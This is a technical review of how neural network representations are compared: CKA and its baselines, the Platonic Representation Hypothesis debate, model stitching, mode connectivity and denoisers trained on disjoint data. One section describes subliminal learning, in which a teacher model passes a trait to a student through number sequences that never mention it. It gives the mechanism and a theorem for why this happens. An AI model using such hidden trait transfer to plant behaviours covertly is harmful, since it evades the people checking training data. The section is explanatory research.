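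CKA can also be low when two layers differ in a way that doesn't affect behaviour. In the four-input example, suppose a classifier answers "yes" if the first unit's activation is above 0.5. Changing the first input's activations from (1, 0) to (10, 0) changes none of the classifier's answers, but lowers CKA from 1 to 0.55. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) cites Davari and colleagues (2022) on this kind of sensitivity.

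Conversely, CKA can be high when two layers differ in an important way. If one unit varies a tenth as much as another and is uncorrelated with it, deleting the less variable unit leaves CKA above 0.999, even if that unit alone determines the answer. Several groups, including Ding and colleagues (2021), have tested similarity measures against one another, and their results show that the choice of measure can change a study's conclusions.

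Other errors come from the number of inputs. If a layer has more units than there are inputs, CCA can usually find weights that reproduce any pattern of activations, so every correlation is 1 and the score is meaningless. CKA has a milder form of the problem. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average when the inputs of one network are shuffled, so that each row of X is paired with a random row of Y:

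average CKA after shuffling = √(P_X · P_Y) / (n − 1)

P is a layer's effective number of dimensions, which is high if the activations vary about equally in many directions. In the four-input example, P is 2 for the original layer and 1.47 after we double the first unit, so shuffling gives an average score of √(2 × 1.47) / 3 = 0.57. The score of 0.86 is therefore less impressive than it would be if shuffling gave an average of zero. With 1,024 inputs and 100 effective dimensions in each layer, the average after shuffling is about 0.1.

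### Untrained networks as a baseline

Shuffling removes every connection between the two sets of activations. Untrained networks are a stricter baseline because they still receive the same inputs. Two layers with random weights can arrange the inputs similarly just because neither has changed the original arrangement much. Agreement already present in untrained networks therefore isn't evidence that training teaches networks the same features.

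In image classifiers, training usually increases the agreement. Kapoor and colleagues found that the average Procrustes score was 145% higher after training than before it in the first half of the network, and 494% higher in the second half. The very first convolutional layers were an exception. They already agreed well before training, and training left their agreement about the same or slightly lower.

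Usama and Chang report that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. They conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture rather than from learning.

These results need not conflict, because Usama and Chang compared models from eight families, with different training data and ways of splitting text into tokens. Training may make such models less similar even if it makes models trained on the same data more similar. CKA also varied widely between layers. In trained models, it was 0.875 in the layers before a linear classifier could predict from the activations whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after that point, so an average over all layers depends heavily on how many of each it includes. The comparison still shows that a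 CKA of 0.8 between two trained models can't be taken as evidence of shared learning without the score for untrained versions of the same models.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Since 2024, much of the debate about similarity has concerned different models rather than repeated runs of one model. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, objective and kind of data. In the best-known evidence, they gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that mKNN between the two rose with the language model's capability.

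This hypothesis concerns a trend as models improve, so it could be true even if two runs of a small network differed a great deal. Close agreement between two runs of the same model would not show that it is true, because those runs share their data, architecture and objective.

If models became alike by representing the world correctly, we would expect their representations to be more similar on problems they solve. Usama and Chang found the opposite across 800 reasoning problems, with more similar representations on problems that most of their models failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). But the pattern reversed for mathematics, and in one of the other three subjects the gap was only 0.007.

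### Calibration and the Aristotelian alternative

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that two side effects of model size had inflated the evidence for the hypothesis. Wider layers can have more effective dimensions, which raises CKA by chance. Researchers also usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they have more chances of a high score.

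Their correction repeats the whole procedure on shuffled data:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, compute the highest score again, and repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

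With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score remains 1. The correction is small for mKNN because shuffled neighbours overlap by only k/(n − 1) on average. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that overlap is about 1%, regardless of layer width.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. They proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

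### Larger test sets and spanning trees

Koepke and colleagues (2026) also questioned the evidence from neighbours. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke's group enlarged the test set to as many as a million image–caption pairs and found that mKNN between vision and language models collapsed unless k grew in proportion to the test set. Koepke's group concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

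Part of the collapse follows from the definition of mKNN. An image's ten nearest neighbours among 256 images may include any photograph of an animal, whereas its ten nearest among a million may all show the same breed of dog. Shi and colleagues measured this on nested sets of between 256 and 16,384 images. With k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times it. When k grew in proportion to the test set, scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other. The models agree less about fine distinctions than about coarse ones, as Koepke and colleagues say, but a falling score doesn't mean that the fine agreement is due to chance.

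*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues' results could reflect either of two differences between CKA and mKNN. CKA is global and uses distances or inner products, while mKNN is local and uses only which points are neighbours.

To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with model size, and its correlation with mKNN across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

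They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight if the two models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

Here d_X and d_Y are the distances in the two models, after a correction for overall scale, and τ is now a tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and 0.39 for τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, local similarity fell to 39% of its original value and global similarity to 35%. This drop alone means little, because a stricter requirement has to lower the scores. More importantly, the rise in similarity with model size also weakened, both locally and globally. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, much more than on how far apart they are.

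Overlap between minimum spanning trees is weaker evidence for global convergence than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that if no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their comparisons, these links made up about 88% of those that two models shared. The overlap therefore mostly measures agreement on nearest neighbours, which would also explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links agreed more often than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grows with model size.

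### Why the criteria conflict

Shi and colleagues argue that the four positions conflict partly because they rest on requirements of different strength. One requirement is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other. From strongest to weakest, two models can agree exactly on

- all distances between inputs;
- all distances up to a uniform rescaling, which makes linear CKA equal to 1;
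- the order of all distances, from the closest pair of inputs to the farthest;
- each input's ranking of the other inputs by distance;
- each input's k nearest neighbours.

If two models agree on the order of all distances, they also agree on the spanning tree. But agreeing on the spanning tree neither implies nor follows from agreeing on the k nearest neighbours. In its idealised form, the Platonic hypothesis concerns the top of this list, while its best-known evidence uses mKNN, which is at the bottom. Two models could have all the same neighbours and still have a low CKA.

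Meeting a stronger requirement guarantees meeting a weaker one only when agreement is perfect. In the example with one extreme input, CKA was 0.95 but no nearest neighbour matched. Vision and language models disagree about which inputs are closer, not only about how far apart they are. When Shi and colleagues allowed for any distortion that preserves the order of distances, it explained almost none of the remaining difference between the models.

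Their objection to the calibration does more damage to the Aristotelian position. The threshold for the best pair of layers is set by the pair that scores highest by chance, which may be a different pair. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large model has 0.55 and 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.40, so the larger model seems less similar, though the score of its best layers may have risen more than chance would explain. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. In the Pythia family, where raw scores grew faster than the threshold, it only lowered the correlation from 0.93 to 0.89.

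When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four language-model families they tested. This suggests that Gröger and colleagues were too quick to reject global convergence, but it doesn't establish it, because two of the families had only three model sizes each. In the middle layers of one family, both CKA and mKNN rose with model size if the researchers first clipped extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done, and fell if they didn't. So even the trend in neighbour overlap, which both sides accept, can depend on how the activations are prepared.

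Shi and colleagues' test with growing image sets also compared agreement between repeated runs of one model with agreement between different models. For the repeated runs, they used the image captions to compare four pairs of Pythia-410M language models trained from different seeds. Their fitted trend implies that neighbour overlap between seeds fell by about 4% as the set grew 64-fold with k fixed at 10. Overlap fell by about 58% between different vision models and by about 91% between vision and language models. Four pairs of one model are limited evidence, but they suggest that runs of the same model agree even on fine distinctions that different models don't share.

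## Joining two networks by stitching and by averaging weights

Two methods test whether one trained network can work with another's activations, which a similarity score doesn't measure. Both combine the two networks into a new one. Stitching connects the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of the other through a small trained layer. By this test, the networks share features if the upper layers of one can use what the lower layers of the other encode. Weight averaging takes the mean of the two networks' weights at each position. It is a stricter test because units in the same position must do roughly the same job.

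### How stitching works

Suppose network B supplies the lower layers and network A the upper layers.

1. Cut both networks at the same layer, and freeze the weights of B's lower part and A's upper part.
2. Insert a connecting layer that turns B's activations into inputs for A. It is usually linear. In a convolutional network, it mixes the channels at each position of the image and uses the same weights at every position.
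3. Train only the connecting layer, on the task that A performs.
4. Compare the stitched network's test loss with that of A.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the difference the stitching penalty:

penalty = min over s of L(A_upper ∘ s ∘ B_lower) − L(A)

Here L is the loss or error on test data, s is the connecting layer, and ∘ means that the part on the right feeds the part on the left. If the penalty is zero, B's lower layers work as well in A as A's own. If it is negative, they work better.

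In the first section's example, two units in B have activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and two units in A have activations (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3). A connecting layer can rebuild A's activations exactly by outputting twice B's first unit plus its second, and B's first unit plus twice its second. The penalty is therefore zero, although no unit has a counterpart in the other network. Adding a thousand units of pure noise to B would lower CKA but need not raise the stitching penalty, because the connecting layer could give those units a weight of zero.

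### Networks trained in different ways

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They joined the lower layers of each of three networks to the upper layers of AlexNet. One network had been trained on ImageNet, like AlexNet, one on photographs of places, and one on a mixture of the two. The table gives the stitched networks' error rates on ImageNet test images. AlexNet's own error rate was 43%.

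| Lower layers up to | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on places | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| conv2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| conv3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| conv4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| conv5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

When Lenc and Vedaldi joined networks without a connecting layer, the error was over 99%. With a connecting layer, the first two layers were nearly interchangeable, even when they came from a network trained to recognise places. The fifth layer was more specific to its task. The networks also differed slightly in architecture, so the 7-point loss at conv5 for the ImageNet network isn't due to the seed alone.

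Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights. They used ResNets of several sizes and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a vision transformer on similar synthetic images. At every layer, the stitched network's error was within about 3 percentage points of the original's. The result was similar when the two networks had also trained on non-overlapping data. They conjecture that, for natural architectures and data, two runs of the same training procedure almost always produce networks that can be stitched at any layer.

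Changing the training objective made little difference. Self-supervised methods train a network on unlabelled images, then fit a simple classifier to its last layer. Bansal and colleagues stitched three such networks to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with a penalty of at most about 5 points. In a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10, the CKA between a self-supervised network and an ordinary one ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, yet the penalty never exceeded 3 points. In the lower half of the network, layers trained only to tell animals from objects, or trained with half the labels randomised, worked about as well as normal ones, but layers trained on entirely random labels did not.

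Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images, then joined the lower layers of each to the upper layers of the 10,000-image network. The lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved that network's accuracy, even though its upper layers had not been trained with them. Having less data hurt the middle layers most and made little difference to the first few. In a follow-up, they trained about half of a network's layers on 5,000 images, froze them and trained the rest on the full set. Accuracy was within 2 or 3 points of normal training.

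A connecting layer could in principle learn the task by itself. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower layers of an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high when they used many untrained layers, so the connecting layer can't learn the task by itself. But the penalty was low when they used only the first few. Good stitching near the input is therefore weak evidence that two runs have learned the same thing, since random weights do almost as well there.

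### Stitching layers that should not match

If stitching measures similarity, a layer should stitch best to its counterpart. But *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) found that stitched small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when the joined layers came from quite different depths, provided the layer from the first network came later than the one it replaced. The researchers suspected that the connecting layer was producing different activations that happened to give similar results, rather than recreating the ones the upper layers normally receive.

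In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) traced the problem to how researchers train the connecting layer. The usual method, task loss matching, adjusts the layer until the stitched network gives the right labels. Direct matching ignores the labels and minimises the distance between the layer's output and the activations it replaces.

Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. They then checked how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself, and how often it matched a layer to the corresponding layer of another network.

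| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Picking at random | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

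Failing to match a layer with itself is a serious fault. Every connecting layer started from the direct-matching solution, which passes the test, but training for better accuracy moved it away from that solution and caused the failure. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task loss matching produces activations that are unlike those the upper layers normally receive but still lead to the right label. This resembles an adversarial attack, except that the altered activations help the network. Lenc and Vedaldi had seen a hint of the problem in 2014, when they trained similar layers to undo the effect of turning an image upside down. In AlexNet's deeper layers, training on the labels gave better accuracy than direct matching but reproduced the original activations less closely.

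No method did well at matching corresponding layers across transformer runs. Neighbouring layers may be too alike to tell apart, so the low figures don't prove that two transformer runs differ more than two ResNet runs.

### Different information, same label

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, raised a more basic objection by stitching networks that they knew relied on different information. They gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green and so on. One network had learned to classify by shape from images with random background colours, and another had learned to classify by colour from images with random digits. The lower layers of the colour network worked when joined to the upper layers of the shape network at every depth, and the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

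To rule out the possibility that information about shape had leaked through the colour network, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain coloured patches with no digit and stitched it into one trained on grey digits. The stitched network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the original network on digits. They also replaced the lower layers with random numbers, grouped into one cluster per class. In an ImageNet classifier that was normally 76.1% accurate, accuracy was below 5% when the clusters replaced only the earliest layers, but rose to 96.6% further up and 100% from the fourth residual block onwards. Upper layers trained to recognise birdsong classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes with 88.4% accuracy, higher than their 78.0% on birdsong.

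Linear algebra explains much of this. A linear map can send ten independent vectors to any ten targets. If the lower layers place each class in a separate, tight cluster, the connecting layer only has to move each cluster to a region that the upper layers assign to some class. That class can even be deliberately wrong. Smith and colleagues cut one network in two and stitched it back together so that it classified every 7 as an 8, and this worked well in the later layers. When they made the random clusters noisier and harder to separate, accuracy fell.

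Some of these tests go beyond what Bansal and colleagues proposed, because the connecting layer was trained on a task the upper layers had never learned. But the first test with coloured digits followed the usual procedure. Bansal and colleagues' control with untrained layers doesn't resolve the objection either, since an untrained network doesn't sort images into classes. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may have failed to find a connecting layer that would have worked.

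Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make precise what a successful stitch implies. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the two layers' activations and Y is the label, perfect stitching in both directions is equivalent to

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

provided that the upper layers make the best possible use of their inputs and the connecting layer can be as complex as necessary. I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about the label once Z₁ is known. In Smith and colleagues' images, the colour fixes the label and so does the digit, so neither adds anything to the other. By this definition, the two networks really are equivalent for the task. They are not equivalent as descriptions of the image, which would require the same equation with the whole input in place of Y.

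The equation also makes Hernandez and colleagues' result less surprising. A late layer has lost much of the image's detail but can still hold everything needed for the label, which is all the upper layers need. Agreement in how the networks arrange inputs is stronger evidence, and *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that a measure of this agreement can bound the error after stitching.

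If stitching two runs with different seeds gives a low penalty, the lower layers of one run preserve the label information that the upper layers of the other use, and a linear map can convert it into a form those layers can use. The two runs may still have extracted this information from different patterns.

### A stitching test for ignored differences

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept Smith and colleagues' criticism and propose a stricter test. It checks whether differences that one network ignores also make no difference to the other:

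1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust it until B's lower layers respond to it almost exactly as they do to x. Call the result x′.
2. Train the connecting layer on the images x′, with A's own answers to x′ as the targets.
3. Measure how well the stitched network agrees with A on ordinary test images.

Suppose B recognises only colour, A recognises only shape, and x is a 7 on an orange background. Then x′ can be an image of orange noise. A detects no 7 in x′ and outputs an unrelated answer, so the connecting layer learns the wrong target for orange. If A also relied on colour, its answer for x′ would be right for x too.

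Athanasiadis and colleagues joined lower layers from four sources to one CIFAR-10 network: the network itself, a run with another seed, a self-supervised network, and a network that had learned to rely on coloured pixels that indicated the class. Ordinary stitching found high agreement in the deep layers for all four. Under the new test, agreement fell to chance for the network that relied on coloured pixels. It also dropped more steeply for the other seed than for the network itself, and more steeply still for the self-supervised network. A change of seed alone therefore seems to alter which differences a network discards.

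When Athanasiadis and colleagues used the true labels as targets instead of A's outputs, the noise-like images trained the connecting layer about as well as ordinary ones, which suggests that the images are not just poor training material. The overall pattern also held for VGG-16 and vision transformers.

The same test gives evidence on whether adversarial training makes networks more alike, which transfer attacks could not settle. Two robust networks with different seeds agreed more than two ordinary networks did, and more than a robust network did with an ordinary one. Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that there is no independent measure of how similar two networks are, so they can't prove that their test is the right one. The test is also demanding, because the images x′ look nothing like photographs, and two networks could disagree about them while using the same patterns in every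 real image.

### The loss barrier

Averaging has no connecting layer to adjust one network to the other. If θ_A and θ_B are lists of all the weights in two networks of the same architecture, the straight line between them consists of the networks with weights (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, for t between 0 and 1. At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along this line:

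barrier = max over t of [ L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − (1 − t)L(θ_A) − tL(θ_B) ]

The last two terms subtract the loss we would see if it changed at a constant rate from one network to the other. If the barrier is about zero, the networks are called linearly connected, and they lie in the same low-loss region, or basin, of weight space.

Two networks can have a high barrier between them even if they compute the same function. The two-unit network from the first section has incoming weights (1, 2) and (3, −1) and outgoing weights 4 and −1. Swapping its units leaves the function unchanged. But if we average the weights of the original and the swapped copy, both units have incoming weights (2, 0.5) and outgoing weight 1.5. For the input (2, 1), the original and the copy output 11, while the averaged network outputs 13.5. For the input (1, 3), they output 28, while the averaged network outputs 10.5.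 If 11 and 28 are the correct outputs, the original and the copy each have a mean squared error of 0 on these two inputs, and the averaged network has an error of about 156.

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that two networks must use different mechanisms if they can't be linearly connected. The swapped copy shows that this can hold only if the comparison first allows for changes that don't affect the function a network computes.

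### Runs that share their early training

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), by Frankle and colleagues, introduced the term linear mode connectivity for the absence of a barrier. They trained one network for a while, made two copies and continued training each with the examples in a different order. If they made the copies late enough in training, there was no barrier between the final networks. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) summarises the result as showing that sharing the first passes through the data is enough to keep two runs in one linearly connected region, even for large image classifiers.

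Kwok and colleagues showed that two runs starting from the same weights can still end up in separate regions after a tiny change at the very start of training. They describe this opening phase as chaotic. Their copies differed by one small disturbance, whereas Frankle and colleagues' copies received different data orders until the end, so the outcome may become fixed at different points in the two experiments.

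A common region is therefore mostly evidence of a common early history. Networks in separate regions can still have compatible features. Bansal and colleagues' networks had different seeds and no shared history, but they could be stitched at every layer.

### Merging networks by reordering units

Entezari and colleagues (2021) conjectured that most barriers between independently trained networks come from permutation symmetry and would vanish if the units of one network were suitably reordered. In the two-unit example, swapping the units back removes the barrier because it makes the two sets of weights identical. Units in independently trained networks have no such exact counterparts, so whether the conjecture holds depends on what training produces.

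Testing this idea requires a good ordering of one network's units. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives three algorithms for finding one. The simplest resembles matching units one-to-one by their activations. If the reordered network can be averaged successfully with the other, then only the order of its units had prevented this.

With these algorithms, Ainsworth and colleagues merged independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 without any barrier, which they believe was a first. They also found nearly a single basin in several other architectures and data sets. This is stronger evidence about units than a low stitching penalty, because the method reorders units without mixing them. It seems to conflict with the many unmatched units that Li and colleagues found in AlexNet, but low loss after averaging doesn't require every pair to match closely. Ainsworth and colleagues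 also report that connectivity depends on how long the networks train and how wide they are; a wider layer offers more candidates for each match.

Ainsworth and colleagues themselves give a counterexample to the idea of a single basin, so the conjecture doesn't hold everywhere. Reordering also failed in Kwok and colleagues' experiment, though failing to find a suitable ordering doesn't by itself refute the conjecture.

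To merge more than two networks, Ainsworth and colleagues repeatedly reorder one network to match the average of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may not lie in a low-loss region, since averaging networks before aligning them usually ruins their accuracy. It proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one, although this takes more computation.

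### More symmetries in transformers

Reordering units isn't enough to align transformers. An attention layer multiplies vectors called queries and keys to compute scores for how strongly one token should draw on another. If one copy of a network has queries ten times as large as the other's and keys a tenth as large, both copies compute the same scores. Averaging their weights makes the queries 5.5 times the original size and the keys 0.55 times, so the scores are about three times too high. No reordering can correct this, and the same problem arises when the queries are mixed by any invertible matrix and the keys are changed to cancel its effect.

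Recent work on transformers, including *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), therefore considers a wider set of transformations. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarizes the field's findings: linear connection typically fails between raw weights but often appears after correcting for symmetries, which can include rotations as well as reorderings. Two networks that connect only after a rotation share a subspace and the way later layers use it, but they need not share individual units. Connecting transformers by rotation therefore supports a weaker claim about shared features than connecting ResNets by reordering.

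### What a shared start can transmit

A shared starting point can also matter when one network learns from another's outputs. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect they call subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design, a prompt tells a language model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats. The teacher then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The teacher's continuations don't mention cats, but a second model, the student, sometimes expresses a fondness for cats after training on them. It may name the cat as its favourite animal or begin an answer with "Purrfect!"

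Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model with public weights. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in a Gemma model. The trait passes mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message about cats that any reader could decode, because a student with different weights should then pick it up too.

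Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. In outline, suppose both models start from weights θ₀, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ. For an input x, let J(x) be the table of derivatives that describes how each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

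step = η · J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

where η is the step size. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is η‖J(x)Δ‖², which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to it, *whatever the input x is about*. If Δ was itself a small step that reduced some loss, such as a penalty for not preferring cats, then the student's step reduces that loss too, or leaves it unchanged to a first approximation.

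A network with a single hidden unit shows how this happens. For a certain input, the unit's activation is 1, the network's "cat" score is twice the activation, and its "number" score is three times the activation. Training the teacher raises the activation to 1.1, so the scores rise from 2 and 3 to 2.2 and 3.3. A student that starts with the teacher's original weights and learns to copy only the number score by changing the same activation also ends up with a cat score of 2.2. But a network that starts with the same two scores and computes them with separate units can learn to output a number score of 3.3 while its cat score stays at 2.

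The theorem covers small changes to the weights and gives no minimum size for the effect. It doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, as in the experiment with cats. The cause in practice is also in dispute. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The paper concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI gives no details of its fine-tuning procedure. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits form clusters, and that a student first moves towards a whole cluster before the effects become more specific.

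For language models, the shared starting weights are usually those of a pretrained model. Teacher and student therefore have much more in common than two runs that start from the same random weights, and they are long past the phase in which a tiny change makes runs diverge. They also share accidental links between unrelated behaviours, such as continuing a list of numbers and liking cats. If these links were the same in every well-trained model, the trait should pass just as easily between models with different starting weights.

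## Networks trained on separate subsets of the data

Networks trained on disjoint subsets of the data share no examples, so they can't agree merely because they saw the same ones. In most comparisons between seeds, by contrast, the networks share their training data, and in subliminal learning they share their starting weights. The main comparison here is between the networks' learned functions, meaning their outputs for every input, rather than between units or directions in a layer.

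### Variance from the data and variance from the seed

Let f be a trained network's output for one fixed input, S the training sample and r the seed. Since S and r are both random, f has a variance, and the law of total variance splits it in two:

Var(f) = mean over S of [Var(f given S)] + variance over S of [mean(f given S)]

The first term is the seed variance, the spread among networks trained on the same sample. The second is the data variance, which is how much the output averaged over all seeds changes from one sample to another.

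Suppose four networks give the following probabilities that a certain image shows a cat:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Subset B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The seed variance is the average of 0.01 and 0.04, which is 0.025. The two means each lie 0.2 from the overall mean of 0.6, so the data variance is 0.04. The two variances sum to 0.065, the variance of all four numbers.

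An experimenter can measure the seed variance by training several networks on each subset with different seeds, and the data variance by averaging the outputs over many seeds for each subset and comparing the averages. Using the same single seed for both subsets requires fewer training runs, but the result also includes the interaction between seed and data. In the example, the variance between subsets is 0.0225 with seed 1 and 0.0625 with seed 2, an average of 0.0425. This is 0.0025 more than the data variance of 0.04 because changing the data affects the output more with seed 2 than with seed 1.

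If networks trained on different data and with different seeds agree closely on many inputs, the variance due to data and the variance due to seed must both be small, because variances can't be negative and so can't cancel each other.

In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal and colleagues (2018) used a decomposition of this kind to separate the effects of optimisation from those of data sampling. They found that total variance can fall as networks get wider, even though, by a textbook argument, it should rise with the number of parameters.

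### What a denoiser learns

The clearest agreement between networks trained on disjoint data comes from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Each step uses a denoiser, a network trained to recover a clean image x from a noisy copy y = x + z, where z is random noise with standard deviation σ. Training minimises the average squared distance between x and the denoiser's output f(y). The best possible output is E[x | y], the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y.

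Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, use a known equation to connect this average with the probability density of noisy images, p_σ:

∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ²

The left side is the score, the direction in which the density rises fastest. Suppose an image has one pixel, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and σ is 0.5. For y = 0.5, a clean value of 1 is about 55 times as likely as −1, so the best guess is 0.964. The score is (0.964 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 1.86, which is positive, so the density rises towards 1.

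A denoiser that is optimal at every noise level therefore determines the density of the clean images, p. For a denoiser that is not optimal, Kadkhodaie and colleagues derive a limit on how far the density it implies, p_θ, can be from p:

D(p ‖ p_θ) ≤ ∫ [MSE(f, σ²) − MSE(f*, σ²)] σ⁻³ dσ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. MSE is the mean squared error, f* is the optimal denoiser, and the integral runs over all noise levels. Because of the factor σ⁻³, the same excess error counts 1,000 times as much at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 1.

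In practice, a denoiser trains on a finite set of images. If it minimised its training error perfectly, it would denoise as if those were the only images that exist, as in the example with two possible pixels, and could generate only those images. Two denoisers trained on disjoint sets can therefore generate the same images only if both depart from this perfect solution in the same way.

### Face denoisers with no training image in common

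Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping subsets of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with the images reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. The subsets contained 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 images. Each denoiser was a UNet with 7.6 million parameters. A UNet is a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. Both networks in a pair then generated images from the same initial noise.

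With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of its own training images, so the two outputs showed different faces. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled a training image but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled the images in either training set. At that size, the denoising error was also about the same on training and test images.

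The researchers compared images by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of corresponding pixels divided by the product of the two images' lengths. It is 1 if one image is a brighter or darker copy of the other. As the subsets grew, the two networks' outputs became more similar to each other and less similar to their closest training images. The second measurement is necessary because photographs of faces have much in common, so if the outputs had merely been typical faces, they would have resembled many training images as much as they resembled each other.

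Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed images with a similarity above 0.95 before training, because near-copies of one photograph in both subsets could also have produced agreement. This filter would not catch two dissimilar photographs of the same person, so the subsets may still have shared some celebrities. But the result also held for photographs of bedrooms, where this problem doesn't arise, and for a second architecture with only 700,000 parameters.

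Even with 100,000 images, the two networks did not always agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show a case in which the networks started from the same noise but produced different faces, with the intermediate images diverging around the middle of the process. Small differences between denoisers can apparently change which face is produced, so comparing final images can make the functions seem more different than they are.

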